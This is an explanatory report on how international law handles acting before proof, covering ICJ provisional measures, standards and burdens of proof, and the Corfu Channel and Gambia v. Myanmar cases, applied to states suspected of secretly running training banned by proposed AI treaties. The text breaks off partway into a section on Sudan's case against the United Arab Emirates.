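# Acting before proof in international law: provisional measures, precaution, self-defense and suspected AI treaty violations

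## What does it mean to act before proof, and which rules apply?

Most legal systems let officials act on suspicion before a trial. Police can arrest suspects and judges can freeze bank accounts before anyone has proved a crime, but punishment and damages wait for the judgment. International law, the law between states, also has early powers like these, but they are spread across fields that developed separately. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, can issue an urgent order while a case is pending. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions over a danger that has not yet caused harm. A single state can sometimes suspend a treaty, withhold something it owes or even use force, based on its own reading of the facts.

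All of these powers address the same practical difficulty. Suppose a treaty forbids some activity, and one party sees signs that another is secretly doing it. Proof may take months to gather, and by then a response may be useless. But if the first state acts now and has misread the signs, it has wronged a state that was complying with the treaty.

This difficulty is acute for large-scale AI training, the long computation that fits a model's internal numbers to data. Training can happen inside an ordinary-looking building, and it produces a file that its owner can copy.

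### A prohibited training run

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty that would ban such training. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, and want to stop anyone from building an AI capable of destroying humanity. Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so they use the amount of computation as a proxy for danger. They measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and limit the total for a training run.

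| Size of the run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors, approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would cover training that companies were already doing when the draft appeared.

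A second rule requires any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (an AI chip made by Nvidia) to be in a declared facility that is open to monitoring. The limit applies to each cluster, not to a country's total. Smaller sets of chips may stay outside these facilities if nobody links them together or uses them for forbidden training. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while a thousand could do so within weeks.

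These two rules pose different problems of proof. An inspector can prove that a cluster is undeclared by finding it and counting the chips. To prove that a training run was prohibited, someone has to show what the chips computed and for how long. Even then the run may be lawful, because the treaty's technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

Proposed AI agreements ban training at different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds four with a numerical ban. Scher and colleagues set the lowest threshold, at 10²⁴ FLOP. Another proposal sets it at 10²⁵ FLOP, and two set it at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher than Scher's. A training run that would be a grave breach of one draft would need only a licence under another.

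No such treaty appears to be in force as of December 2026. In July 2025 China became the first major power to formally propose an international AI institution, according to a post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, according to both governments' statements in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The same month, Koh and Walton (2026) urged international lawyers to help regulate the technology quickly in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*.

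The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Donald Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi Jinping called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The US Treasury secretary said afterwards that they agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of this limits how much computation a state may use for training. The incident channel is closest to this report's subject, since a worried government could use it to ask for an explanation before taking other action.

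### Why the signs are ambiguous

A government that suspects a hidden training run would probably start with the chips, because only a few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which leaves something like a million chips unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have likely brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. But a missing chip may be in a warehouse or a repair shop, or answering customers' questions for a company that hasn't reported it. A purchase shows only that someone could train a model.

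Heat and electricity use reveal large sites. About 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts and need heavy cooling equipment, which looks odd on a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a program that searches satellite images for data centers found every one in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container. So detection becomes poor at around the size where a cluster could still exceed 10²⁴ FLOP within weeks.

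The size of a power load alone does not show what it is used for, either. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts.

Suppose the government has found a data center and knows it holds AI chips. Those chips may be training a new model or running an old one, which most draft treaties would allow. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies whether an electricity meter on the site could be used to distinguish the two. In training, thousands of chips compute together, pause to exchange results and start again about once a second, and the power draw rises and falls with them. In simulated data, the paper's detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings,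 with a false-alarm rate of 1%. No one has yet tried the method on a real facility of this size. Other periodic work, including some lawful uses of AI models, can also trigger the detector. A treaty might also permit smaller training runs, and the detector would flag those without showing whether they had exceeded the limit.

Kimpson and colleagues also designed a test that watches a site for a whole day and wrongly flags about one honest site in a thousand. If inspectors used it on a thousand metered sites, one of which hid a training run, they should expect roughly two alarms that day, one true and one false, so any given alarm would have about an even chance of being right. The odds would be worse if some honest sites did ordinary work that resembles training. The meter also has to be on the premises, so it is of little use to a foreign government without access to the site.

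Network traffic is of limited help because the heavy exchange of data between chips stays inside the building. Only modest, irregular traffic, such as data downloads and software updates, crosses the outside connection.

People can report a project's purpose, which sensors can't detect. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate whistleblower programs and interviews as likely to be effective for a wide range of claims. But an informant may know only part of the project, or may be lying. In February 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. That claim rested largely on one informant, who admitted years later that he had invented it.

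Several independent signs together are much stronger evidence than any one of them. A building with unusual cooling, a large power load and an undeclared delivery of chips is far more suspicious than one with only the power load. The natural next step is to inspect the inside, where a data center is unmistakable. But inspectors need a right to enter, and Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), expect well-hidden sites with strong security to remain hard to find.

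### Who may do anything about it

No international police force has a general power to search buildings on a state's territory. Foreign officials need that state's consent, given either at the time or in advance through a treaty. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, parties would consent in advance to challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at another party's request.

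Courts depend on consent as well. Under Article 36 of its Statute, the ICJ can decide a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction. They can accept it for one case, through a clause in a treaty, or by a general declaration made in advance. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom has such a declaration in force. A state that wanted to sue the United States or China over AI training would therefore normally need such a clause in a treaty that both had joined.

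Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans states from threatening or using force against one another, with two exceptions: self-defense against an armed attack, under Article 51, and action that the Security Council has authorised. The ICJ has affirmed that the ban covers every kind of weapon, as an article at Just Security points out, and most rules of international law are general enough to apply to new inventions in the same way. Bombing a data center is a use of force even if the computers inside are training a superintelligence.

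### Trigger, standard and burden

Arguments about acting on suspicion often run together three matters that the law treats separately.

The legal trigger is what must be true before a power becomes available. For a response to a treaty violation, the trigger might be that a party trained a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. For self-defense it is an armed attack.

The standard of proof is how convinced the decision-maker must be that the trigger exists. It can range from "at least arguable" through "more likely than not" to near-certainty.

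The burden of proof determines which side loses if a fact remains in doubt. It usually falls on the state that alleges the fact.

If the meter alarm has an even chance of being right, it is probably enough under a rule that requires only an arguable violation. Under a "more likely than not" rule, it falls just short, and the accusing state loses because it carries the burden of proof. If the accused state carried the burden instead, the same evidence would give the opposite result, because that state would have to show that it was not training, and unresolved doubt would count against it.

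Better evidence does not give a state the right to act if the legal condition for acting is not met. A government might have perfect proof of a prohibited training run, including logs and a confession, and still have no right to use force, because breaking a treaty on AI training is not in itself an armed attack. Much of the disagreement over AI and the use of force is likely to be about whether this legal condition is met, which better satellites or meters will not settle.

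Some triggers concern future harm. The Security Council may act on a "threat to the peace", and a state may sometimes excuse a breach by pointing to a grave and imminent peril. A decision-maker can be sure that a serious risk exists without knowing whether the harm will ever come. "Acting before proof" can therefore mean acting while the facts are disputed, or acting on established facts whose consequences nobody can predict. A suspected training run would usually involve both kinds of uncertainty, since outsiders would know neither what the chips were doing nor how dangerous the finished model would be.

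Treaty drafters can also change what a state has to prove. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, unauthorised AI development beyond the limits counts as an attempt to create superintelligence whatever the developer intended, so an accusing state would have to prove only the development itself.

### Three routes

The mildest option is to go to court. If the court has jurisdiction, a state can bring a case and immediately request provisional measures, which are binding interim orders that protect the parties' rights until judgment. Such an order might require the other side to pause an activity or preserve evidence. The ICJ cannot itself force a government to obey.

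The Security Council is more powerful but less predictable. Once it finds a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the Charter, it can require every UN member to impose sanctions and can authorise force. Such a decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States and China both hold a veto, so either could block Council action against a run on its own territory.

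The remaining option is for a state to act alone or with its allies. Some responses, such as a protest, an end to voluntary aid or a refusal of visas, need no legal justification because they break no obligation. Other responses do need one. A state may take a countermeasure, a non-forcible act that would otherwise be unlawful, to press a wrongdoing state to comply. It may also suspend a treaty after a material breach by the other side, or plead necessity to excuse its own breach. Self-defense is the only one of these grounds that permits force.

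A state that acts alone is the first to judge its own case. No one has to approve the evidence beforehand, and often no court will have jurisdiction to examine it afterwards. If a court does examine it and finds the suspicion was wrong, the state will generally have committed a violation itself and owe reparation to the state it accused.

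## How much proof does the International Court of Justice need to find a violation?

A state that sues at the ICJ must normally prove the facts behind its claim. In a genocide case, as Just Security explains, the applicant carries the full burden of proof on every element. The Court must reject the claim if the applicant's evidence is missing or unpersuasive, even if the respondent offers no evidence.

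Judges sometimes relax this rule when a claimant would have to prove that something did not happen. In a case decided in 2010, Guinea alleged that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had denied procedural protections to Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman it had detained and expelled. The Court reasoned that a public authority can usually show it followed a procedure by producing the paperwork, so Guinea did not have to carry the whole burden on that point. A state that accused another of never inspecting its own data centers could make a similar argument.

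The Court's Statute does not set a standard of proof, and the judges have seldom spelled one out for ordinary claims. Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained in 2003 that parties had little to go on beyond a general agreement that graver charges need stronger evidence. The standard is clearer for the gravest charges, for which the Court required "fully conclusive" evidence in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), its first judgment on whether a state had committed genocide. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic considers this practically equivalent to proof beyond a reasonable doubt, a phrase the Court avoided because of its link with criminal trials. In the second part of *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), published on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, he adds that the same standard would probably apply to war crimes and crimes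 against humanity.

Nobody knows where a prohibited training run would fall on this scale. A company slightly exceeding a computing limit looks like a routine breach, while an accusation that a government is secretly building superintelligence would be among the most serious a state could face. The accusing state might do better to plead the lesser charge, because in the Court's first case Britain's lesser charge succeeded after its more serious one failed for lack of proof.

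### The mines in the Corfu Channel

On October 22, 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. More than forty sailors died. Britain sued Albania but could not show who had laid the mines. It alleged that two Yugoslav ships had done so with Albania's connivance, and a former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen the ships loading mines. In its 1949 judgment, the Court found this evidence insufficient because so grave a charge required more certainty.

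Britain won on a narrower claim, that Albania knew about the minefield and failed to warn approaching ships. The Court refused to presume this knowledge merely because the mines were in Albanian waters. It held that control of territory does not by itself shift the burden of proof, but does affect the kind of evidence a claimant can use. Britain could not investigate on Albania's shore, so the Court allowed it to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. Such evidence has special weight when several linked facts lead to the same conclusion.

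Albania kept a close watch on the strait, and its coastal guns had fired at British cruisers that May. After the explosions, it protested loudly about the British navy but not about the mining of its waters, and it opened no judicial investigation. Naval experts sent to the site by the Court concluded that lookouts on the coast would have noticed minelayers in normal weather. From this evidence, the judges decided that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge. They later awarded Britain about £844,000.

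The Court also held unanimously that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy had swept the strait against Albania's clearly expressed wishes and cut loose 22 mines. Britain argued that it had to secure the evidence before someone removed it. The Court feared that a right to intervene for evidence would in practice belong to the most powerful states. Yet the judges relied on what the sweep had found, and the only remedy they gave Albania was a declaration that Britain had acted unlawfully.

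The case supports two conclusions about a suspected data center. If the host state keeps everyone out, a claimant can rely on indirect evidence from chip deliveries, heat and power use, but it must still rule out innocent explanations such as a cryptocurrency mine. If foreign agents break in to copy the training logs, they violate the host's sovereignty even if the logs prove that the host broke the treaty. A court might still use the logs, which gives a government some reason to break in and accept the court's reprimand.

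### What counted as proof against Myanmar

The Court most recently assessed evidence in a case about the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. In 2016 and 2017 Myanmar's army carried out what it called clearance operations in northern Rakhine State. According to the Court's account, as summarised by the journalist Amos (2026) in *THE COURT FINALLY SAID THE WORD*, the security forces killed about 10,000 Rohingya civilians, committed widespread rape and burned hundreds of villages. The Gambia filed the case against Myanmar in November 2019. It had suffered no harm itself, but the Court ruled in 2022 that any party to the Genocide Convention may sue another, since all share an interest in preventing genocide.

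On November 19, 2026, the Court held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. It had never before found a state responsible for committing genocide. It ordered Myanmar to set up a programme of restitution and compensation and to report back within two years.

In *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2026), the ICJ kept its "fully conclusive" standard and again required greater certainty for more serious allegations. The Court addressed questions of proof in paragraphs 78 to 131 of the judgment. Judge Hilary Charlesworth, who voted with the majority, had urged it to reconsider the standard.

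In its earlier genocide cases, on Bosnia and Croatia, the Court could draw on criminal judgments from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In the Myanmar case, the judges relied mainly on two UN bodies, a Fact-Finding Mission and the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, which collects evidence for use in court.

Myanmar challenged the evidence from both the mission and the Mechanism. Its lead counsel, Christopher Staker, argued that the mission's reports fell short of the Court's evidentiary standard, according to CNI Myanmar (2026). He also pointed out that the Mechanism had supplied only 42 relevant witness statements and that The Gambia relied on just 12 of them. Opinio Juris (2026) summarised Myanmar's broader objection as a warning against outsourcing judges' work to bodies that are not courts.

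The Fact-Finding Mission had applied a "reasonable grounds to believe" standard, which is much lower than the Court's own, so the judges treated its findings with some caution. But EJIL: Talk! reports that they also found its methods rigorous and on the whole judged it more credible than similar sources in earlier cases. They gave considerable weight to the Mechanism's reports because it had gathered its evidence with the criminal standard in mind. An inspectorate under an AI treaty would probably face the same questions, so its choice of methods and standard of proof would matter long before any dispute reached a court.

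Myanmar had refused to let the Fact-Finding Mission into the country. The Court addressed Myanmar's non-cooperation when it discussed how much weight to give the evidence (paras. 128–131), and dealt with the burden of proof separately (para. 79). A state's obstruction can therefore affect how judges weigh the evidence without requiring that state to prove its innocence.

In earlier cases the Court was reluctant to act against governments that withheld evidence. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain withheld naval orders, citing secrecy, and the judges drew no conclusion against it. In the Bosnian case, Serbia handed over defense council records with passages blacked out, and the Court declined to demand the full text. A government that refused to produce AI training logs for national security reasons could cite both decisions.

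### The only reasonable inference

Genocide requires an intent to destroy a protected group, in whole or in part. Mass killing without that intent may be a crime against humanity, but it is not genocide. Governments rarely write that intent down, so judges usually have to infer it from what soldiers and officials did. In the Bosnian case, the Court accepted a pattern of conduct as proof only if it could point only to genocidal intent. In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), the Court gave the test its current wording, which requires genocidal intent to be the only reasonable inference from the conduct.

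In the Myanmar case, the judges first assembled the facts that might support the inference, including discriminatory laws, hate speech, attacks on children, sexual violence, and the burning of Rohingya villages followed by the organised settlement of other communities on the same land. They then considered other explanations, including Myanmar's argument that its army had been responding to insurgent attacks. The majority concluded that the only reasonable inference was an intent to destroy a substantial part of the Rohingya in northern Rakhine.

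Klamberg (2026) explains in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that the Court's judges agreed that genocidal intent need not be a state's only intent. An army may want both to drive people out and to destroy them as a group. So an alternative explanation defeats a genocide claim only if the evidence supports it and it is incompatible with genocidal intent.

The six dissenters accepted the test but disagreed with the result. They were Vice-President Sebutinde, Judges Tomka, Abraham, Xue and Nolte, and Judge ad hoc Kress, who joined the bench for this case alone. They thought that even if all the evidence from the UN bodies was true, it did not establish genocidal intent as the only reasonable inference. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), they accused the majority of keeping the old wording of the test while treating the evidence much more flexibly, in a way that blurs the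 line between genocide and ethnic cleansing. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, share this worry and doubt that blurring the line will strengthen the Genocide Convention.

Milanovic thinks the dissenters have a point about what the Court did, but regards the majority's approach as legitimate on the whole. It isn't clear that Bosnia and Croatia would have lost their claims that Serbia committed genocide if the Court had treated their evidence the same way. Judges evidently have a lot of discretion even under a strict formula, so a state planning to sue cannot tell from the words "fully conclusive" how much evidence it will need.

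A cap on computation removes the need to prove intent, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a judgment. A prohibited training run could be over within weeks, while The Gambia waited seven years for its judgment, although the Court issued an interim order in January 2020.

### A duty that begins before proof

The Genocide Convention requires states to prevent genocide as well as to refrain from it, and the duty to prevent would be pointless if it began only after a judgment. In the Bosnian case, the Court worked out when this duty begins. Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys around Srebrenica in July 1995. The Court found that this was genocide but that the killers had not acted on Serbia's behalf.

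Bosnia argued that Serbia was at least complicit, since it had supplied those forces with money and weapons. This argument also failed, because Bosnia could not conclusively show that leaders in Belgrade knew, when they provided the aid, that a genocide was about to happen or under way.

The claim that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide succeeded on much the same facts. The Court held that the duty to act arises as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk that genocide will be committed. Serbia had great influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and information that gave cause for serious concern, and it did not need to be certain that genocide would follow.

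Bosnia still had to prove to a high level of certainty that a serious risk existed, that Serbia knew or should have known of it, and that Serbia had means of influence it did not use. It did not have to show that Serbia could have stopped the killing, although this did matter for compensation. Bosnia received a declaration but no money because nobody could establish that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had tried.

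The 2007 judgment also limited a state's responsibility to cases where genocide took place. A state had to act as soon as it learned of the risk, but if it ignored clear warnings and no genocide followed, it had committed no breach.

The 2026 judgment appears to remove this limit. Pavlopoulos (2026), in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, reads it as recognising that a state may breach the duty when there is a serious risk of genocide. Milanovic, in the first part of the analysis on EJIL: Talk!, calls the duty to prevent the one clear departure from the Court's earlier case law. Amos reports that Myanmar knew or should have known of the risk and did nothing. Because a genocide followed, Myanmar would have lost this point under the old rule too. The harder case will be one in which the feared genocide never happens and a claimant has to prove that the risk was serious.

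### Beyond genocide

The Court based this duty on Article I of the Genocide Convention, in which states expressly undertake to prevent genocide, rather than on a general principle. In 2007 it declined to say whether states have a general duty to stop others from violating important rules of international law, and it noted that duties to prevent vary from one treaty to another.

Similar duties exist elsewhere. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998) that police must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to a particular person's life. In environmental law, a state planning a project that risks significant harm across a border must first assess the project's effects. The ICJ found in 2015 that Costa Rica had breached this duty when it built a road along a river on the Nicaraguan border, even though Nicaragua failed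 to prove that the road had caused significant harm.

The Corfu Channel judgment contains a broader rule, not limited to one treaty, that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Britain therefore had to prove Albania's knowledge. A government that had honestly failed to notice a company's hidden cluster might not be in breach. Unless a treaty had settled the matter, states would also dispute whether training a model violates another state's rights at all.

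For AI training, then, a duty that arises once there is a serious risk would most likely have to come from the treaty itself. Besides promising not to train models above a limit, the parties would have to promise to prevent others from doing so, because the first promise covers only a government's own conduct.

Even the duty to prevent genocide gives a state no new powers over other states. The Court held in 2007 that how much a state must do depends largely on its capacity to influence the people involved, and that it may act only within international law. If an AI treaty contained a similar duty, a country that supplied chips to a suspected site might have to halt deliveries and press the host government for an inspection, but it would still need that government's consent to enter the site.

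## How much must a state show to get an urgent court order?

The Gambia waited seven years for its judgment against Myanmar but got an interim order in about ten weeks. Article 41 of the ICJ's Statute lets the Court order provisional measures "if it considers that circumstances so require". Without such measures, the right a state sued to protect could be worthless by the time it won.

For decades many governments treated these orders as recommendations. That changed with a case about two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, whom Arizona had sentenced to death without telling them that they could contact the German consulate. Germany sued the United States the day before Walter's execution in March 1999. The ICJ ordered the US government to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution, but Arizona carried it out. In *LaGrand* (2001), the Court held that its interim orders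 are legally binding and that the United States had breached this one.

### The five conditions

A binding order can restrict a state for years before anyone has proved that it did something wrong, so the Court has developed conditions for granting one. *Pick and Choose at the ICJ* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), by the legal scholar Quazi Omar Foysal, traces when the Court introduced each condition.

| Condition | What the requesting state must show | Introduced |
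|---|---|---|
| Prima facie jurisdiction | At first sight, the Court has the power to decide the case | 1972 |
| Plausible rights | The rights it wants to protect are at least arguable | 2009 |
| Link | The measures it requests would protect those rights | 2007 |
| Risk of irreparable prejudice | Without an order, the rights could suffer harm that a final judgment could not repair | 1991 |
| Urgency | The risk is real and imminent, so the harm could come before the judgment | 1991 |

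The Court grants an order only if the request meets all five conditions. Suppose a state asked it to halt a suspected training run under an AI treaty. To show irreparable prejudice, the state could argue that the owner of a finished model can copy it, so a later order to delete it might achieve nothing. The link condition would limit what the state could ask for. It could request a pause in training, which would protect its right under the treaty, but not the handover of all the other side's AI research, which would go well beyond that right.

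Plausibility has caused the most trouble, because judges still disagree about what has to be plausible.

### Where plausibility came from

In 1991 Denmark was planning a bridge across the Great Belt, a strait at the entrance to the Baltic Sea. Finland complained that tall oil rigs from its shipyards would not fit underneath. The ICJ refused to halt the project because the bridge would not block the strait before the end of 1994, and the judges expected to decide the case by then. They warned Denmark, however, that it was building at its own risk. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen agreed with the refusal but argued that a state seeking interim protection should first show at least a possibility that its claimed right exists.

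After *LaGrand* this argument became more pressing. In 2006 Argentina asked the Court to stop Uruguay from building pulp mills on a river the two countries share. The Court refused for lack of urgency. In *Separate opinion of Judge Abraham* (2006), Ronny Abraham agreed with the result but wanted the Court to explain how far it should look into the merits at this stage. He was later one of the six dissenters in the Myanmar case.

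Many scholars thought the judges should assume that the claimed rights existed and ask only whether those rights were in danger. Abraham considered this a mistake because the respondent has rights too, including at least the right to do whatever international law does not forbid. A binding order restricts that freedom, unlike a recommendation, and he thought the Court could not impose such a restriction just because another state said it needed protection. He concluded that the judges had to carry out "some minimum review" of the merits.

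He was less sure how strict this review should be. The requesting state might have to show some degree of probability that it holds the right and that the other side is likely to infringe it. Or it might be enough that the right is "not patently non-existent" and that nobody can clearly rule out an infringement. He cared most that the arguments be serious.

The Court adopted a plausibility condition three years later, in *Belgium v. Senegal* (2009). Belgium wanted Senegal to prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, Chad's former dictator, who was living in Senegal. In paragraph 57 of its order, the Court held that it should grant interim measures only if the rights asserted are "at least plausible". Belgium met this condition because its claim rested on a possible reading of the Convention against Torture. The Court still refused the measures because Senegal had promised not to let Habré leave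 and the judges saw no urgency.

### A plausible right or a plausible violation?

Belgium only had to show that the law might give it the right it claimed. Even that can be difficult if the legal theory is new. Under an AI treaty, for example, states might disagree about whether ten small training runs count as one large run if a company later merges the results. The accusing state would then have to show that its reading of the treaty is at least arguable.

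But if the treaty plainly bans a training run of a certain size, the other parties' right to compliance is beyond dispute. If the court considered only that right, any party could pass the test with no evidence that anyone was training anything. The court would protect an innocent state from a baseless accusation at this step only if it also considered the alleged violation.

Lando (2018), in *Plausibility in the Provisional Measures Jurisprudence of the International Court of Justice*, argues that the Court moved to this more demanding test in 2016. Equatorial Guinea had complained that French authorities seized a building in Paris that it said housed its embassy. The law clearly protects diplomatic premises, so the only doubt was whether the building qualified, and the judges looked at evidence of how Equatorial Guinea had used it. Saengkrai and Yüksel (2026), in *The LaGrand effect*, find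 that the Court has since examined some evidence of a violation in most cases, but not all. They attribute part of this inconsistency to the parties, since respondents have an incentive to argue for a stricter test.

The stricter test decided part of *Ukraine v. Russia* in 2017. Ukraine accused Russia of financing terrorism by supplying armed groups in eastern Ukraine. The treaty on terrorist financing covers money or other assets only if the provider intends them to be used for certain attacks or knows they will be. The attacks must also have a particular purpose, such as intimidating a population. The Court found too little evidence of intention, knowledge or purpose to make the claim plausible, so it ordered nothing under that treaty.

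Ukraine did better with a second claim, that Russia was discriminating against Crimean Tatars and ethnic Ukrainians in Crimea. The judges found some of these allegations plausible and ordered Russia to stop restricting the Mejlis, the Tatars' representative body, and to make education in Ukrainian available.

Less than three years later, Myanmar used the same reasoning to argue that The Gambia had to show plausible evidence of genocidal intent. In its order of January 23, 2020, the Court declined to decide at that stage whether the intent existed. It found the Rohingya's right to protection from genocide plausible based on UN resolutions and the reports of the Fact-Finding Mission, one of which had concluded that there were grounds for inferring genocidal intent.

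The Court unanimously ordered Myanmar to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts, make sure that its army and any irregular units did not commit them, preserve evidence and report regularly to the Court.

*Genocide Without Intent?* (2026) criticises the Court for finding plausibility in genocide cases without an explicit finding on intent. Those decisions are hard to reconcile with the one in 2017, when Ukraine's terrorism claim failed for lack of evidence about a state of mind. The best explanation may be that The Gambia had a UN report on intent and Ukraine had nothing comparable, but the Court has not given that explanation.

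### What the Court decided about Gaza

South Africa sued Israel under the Genocide Convention on December 29, 2023, and the Court issued an order four weeks later. Its president, Joan Donoghue, said that at least some of the rights South Africa claimed were plausible, according to IPS's *ICJ Orders Israel to Take All Measures to Prevent Genocide in Gaza* (2024). The judges cited UN accounts of death and destruction in Gaza and statements by senior Israeli officials. They ordered Israel to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts, punish incitement and let in aid, but did not order a ceasefire.

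Many news reports took this to mean that the Court had found a plausible case of genocide. Donoghue, whose term had ended by then, corrected them in a BBC interview in April 2024. She said the Court had decided that Palestinians had a plausible right to be protected from genocide and that South Africa could bring the claim, but had not decided that the claim of genocide was plausible.

Her account fits the wording of the order, but other judges have described the test differently. Michael Becker compares their views in Verfassungsblog's *Nicaragua Comes Up Empty* (2024). Judge Yuji Iwasawa, now the Court's president, agrees with Donoghue that plausibility concerns rights, and thinks evidence of violations belongs under the conditions of irreparable prejudice and urgency. Judge Dire Tladi thinks the plausibility test should require a state to show some prospect of winning, which includes a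 plausible infringement. Awn Al-Khasawneh, whom Nicaragua appointed as a judge for its case against Germany, wrote that the Court had found Israel "to be plausibly engaged in an ongoing genocide".

This disagreement usually makes little difference to a state preparing a request. Even on Iwasawa's view, the state needs evidence of a real and imminent risk to its rights, and evidence of past violations is usually the best way to show one. The Court found such a risk in Gaza, and Donoghue's correction doesn't affect that finding. The disagreement matters more when a state has good evidence of danger but little evidence of a breach. For instance, a government might know that a rival has assembled enough chips for a prohibited training run, but not whether the run has begun. Its request would have a better chance if the judges considered the evidence only when assessing risk.

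Whether the Court finds a claim plausible is also a poor guide to the final result. In its 2024 judgment on Ukraine's claims, the Court held that Ukraine had not proved that the ban on the Mejlis was racial discrimination. It did find that Russia had breached a duty to investigate people suspected of financing terrorism, an issue on which Ukraine had failed to get an interim order.

### Objections to the test

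Judge Abdul Koroma objected early to the new plausibility condition. In a 2011 border dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, he voted for interim measures but complained that the Court had introduced the condition without citing a precedent or explaining why it was needed. Koroma (2011), in *Separate opinion of Judge Koroma*, pointed out that "plausible" in English can describe a claim that sounds true but is false. He also could not tell whether the condition applied to the law, the facts or both, and he feared that such a vague word would make orders too easy to get.

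Koroma did not object to screening out hopeless cases. He suggested requiring evidence that, if uncontradicted, would establish the right, or a reasonable interpretation of the law or the facts. Becker replies to later critics that a test limited to rights is coherent but matters only when the right is in doubt. He accepts that the Court could extend the test to the alleged violation, but that would be a different standard, which nobody has defined.

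In separate opinions in the Ukraine and Myanmar cases, Judge Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, a former president of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, argued that human vulnerability was a more compelling test than the plausibility of rights. Judges would then focus on the people in danger and how badly they needed protection. But people can be in great danger even when the respondent has done nothing unlawful, which was Abraham's reason for requiring some review of the merits. It is also unclear how the test would apply to a training run that might endanger everyone but has not yet put any particular group at risk.

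A more recent complaint is that the Court no longer applies its conditions consistently. In 2024 Nicaragua asked it to make Germany suspend military aid to Israel. The judges refused by 15 votes to 1, in a few paragraphs that did not go through any of the five conditions. They noted that German arms exports to Israel had fallen sharply since November 2023 and that Germany reviewed export licences for the risk of war crimes. Three weeks later, in *Mexico v. Ecuador*, they considered only risk and urgency. In September 2025, in a new case between Equatorial Guinea and France, they considered only plausibility.

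Foysal calls this a "pick and choose" approach and warns that it makes the Court look arbitrary. Iwasawa answers that once a request fails one condition, the Court need not discuss the rest. Nolte, in *Declaration of Judge Nolte* (2024), accepts this only in part. He argues that the Court must consider jurisdiction first because even a refusal is a ruling on the dispute between two states, which the Court may not make without apparent authority. Skipping jurisdiction can also waste time. If Mexico returned with a more urgent request, the Court could hardly reject it for lack of jurisdiction without admitting that it should have done so the first time. Tladi defended the flexible approach in Nicaragua's case, where Germany had given assurances, but criticised it in the 2025 case, where France had given none.

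The Court has so far taken these shortcuts only when refusing an order, so a state that wants one should still expect to have to meet all five conditions. The question the judges passed over in Nicaragua's case has since come up again. In September 2026 Germany argued that they had no jurisdiction, according to AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026).

### Urgency without jurisdiction

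In March 2025 Sudan sued the United Arab Emirates (UAE), alleging that the UAE had armed and financed the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting in Sudan's civil war. Sudan accused the group of genocide against the Masalit, a people in West Darfur, through mass killings, rape and the burning of villages. If the accusations were true, an order was urgently needed.

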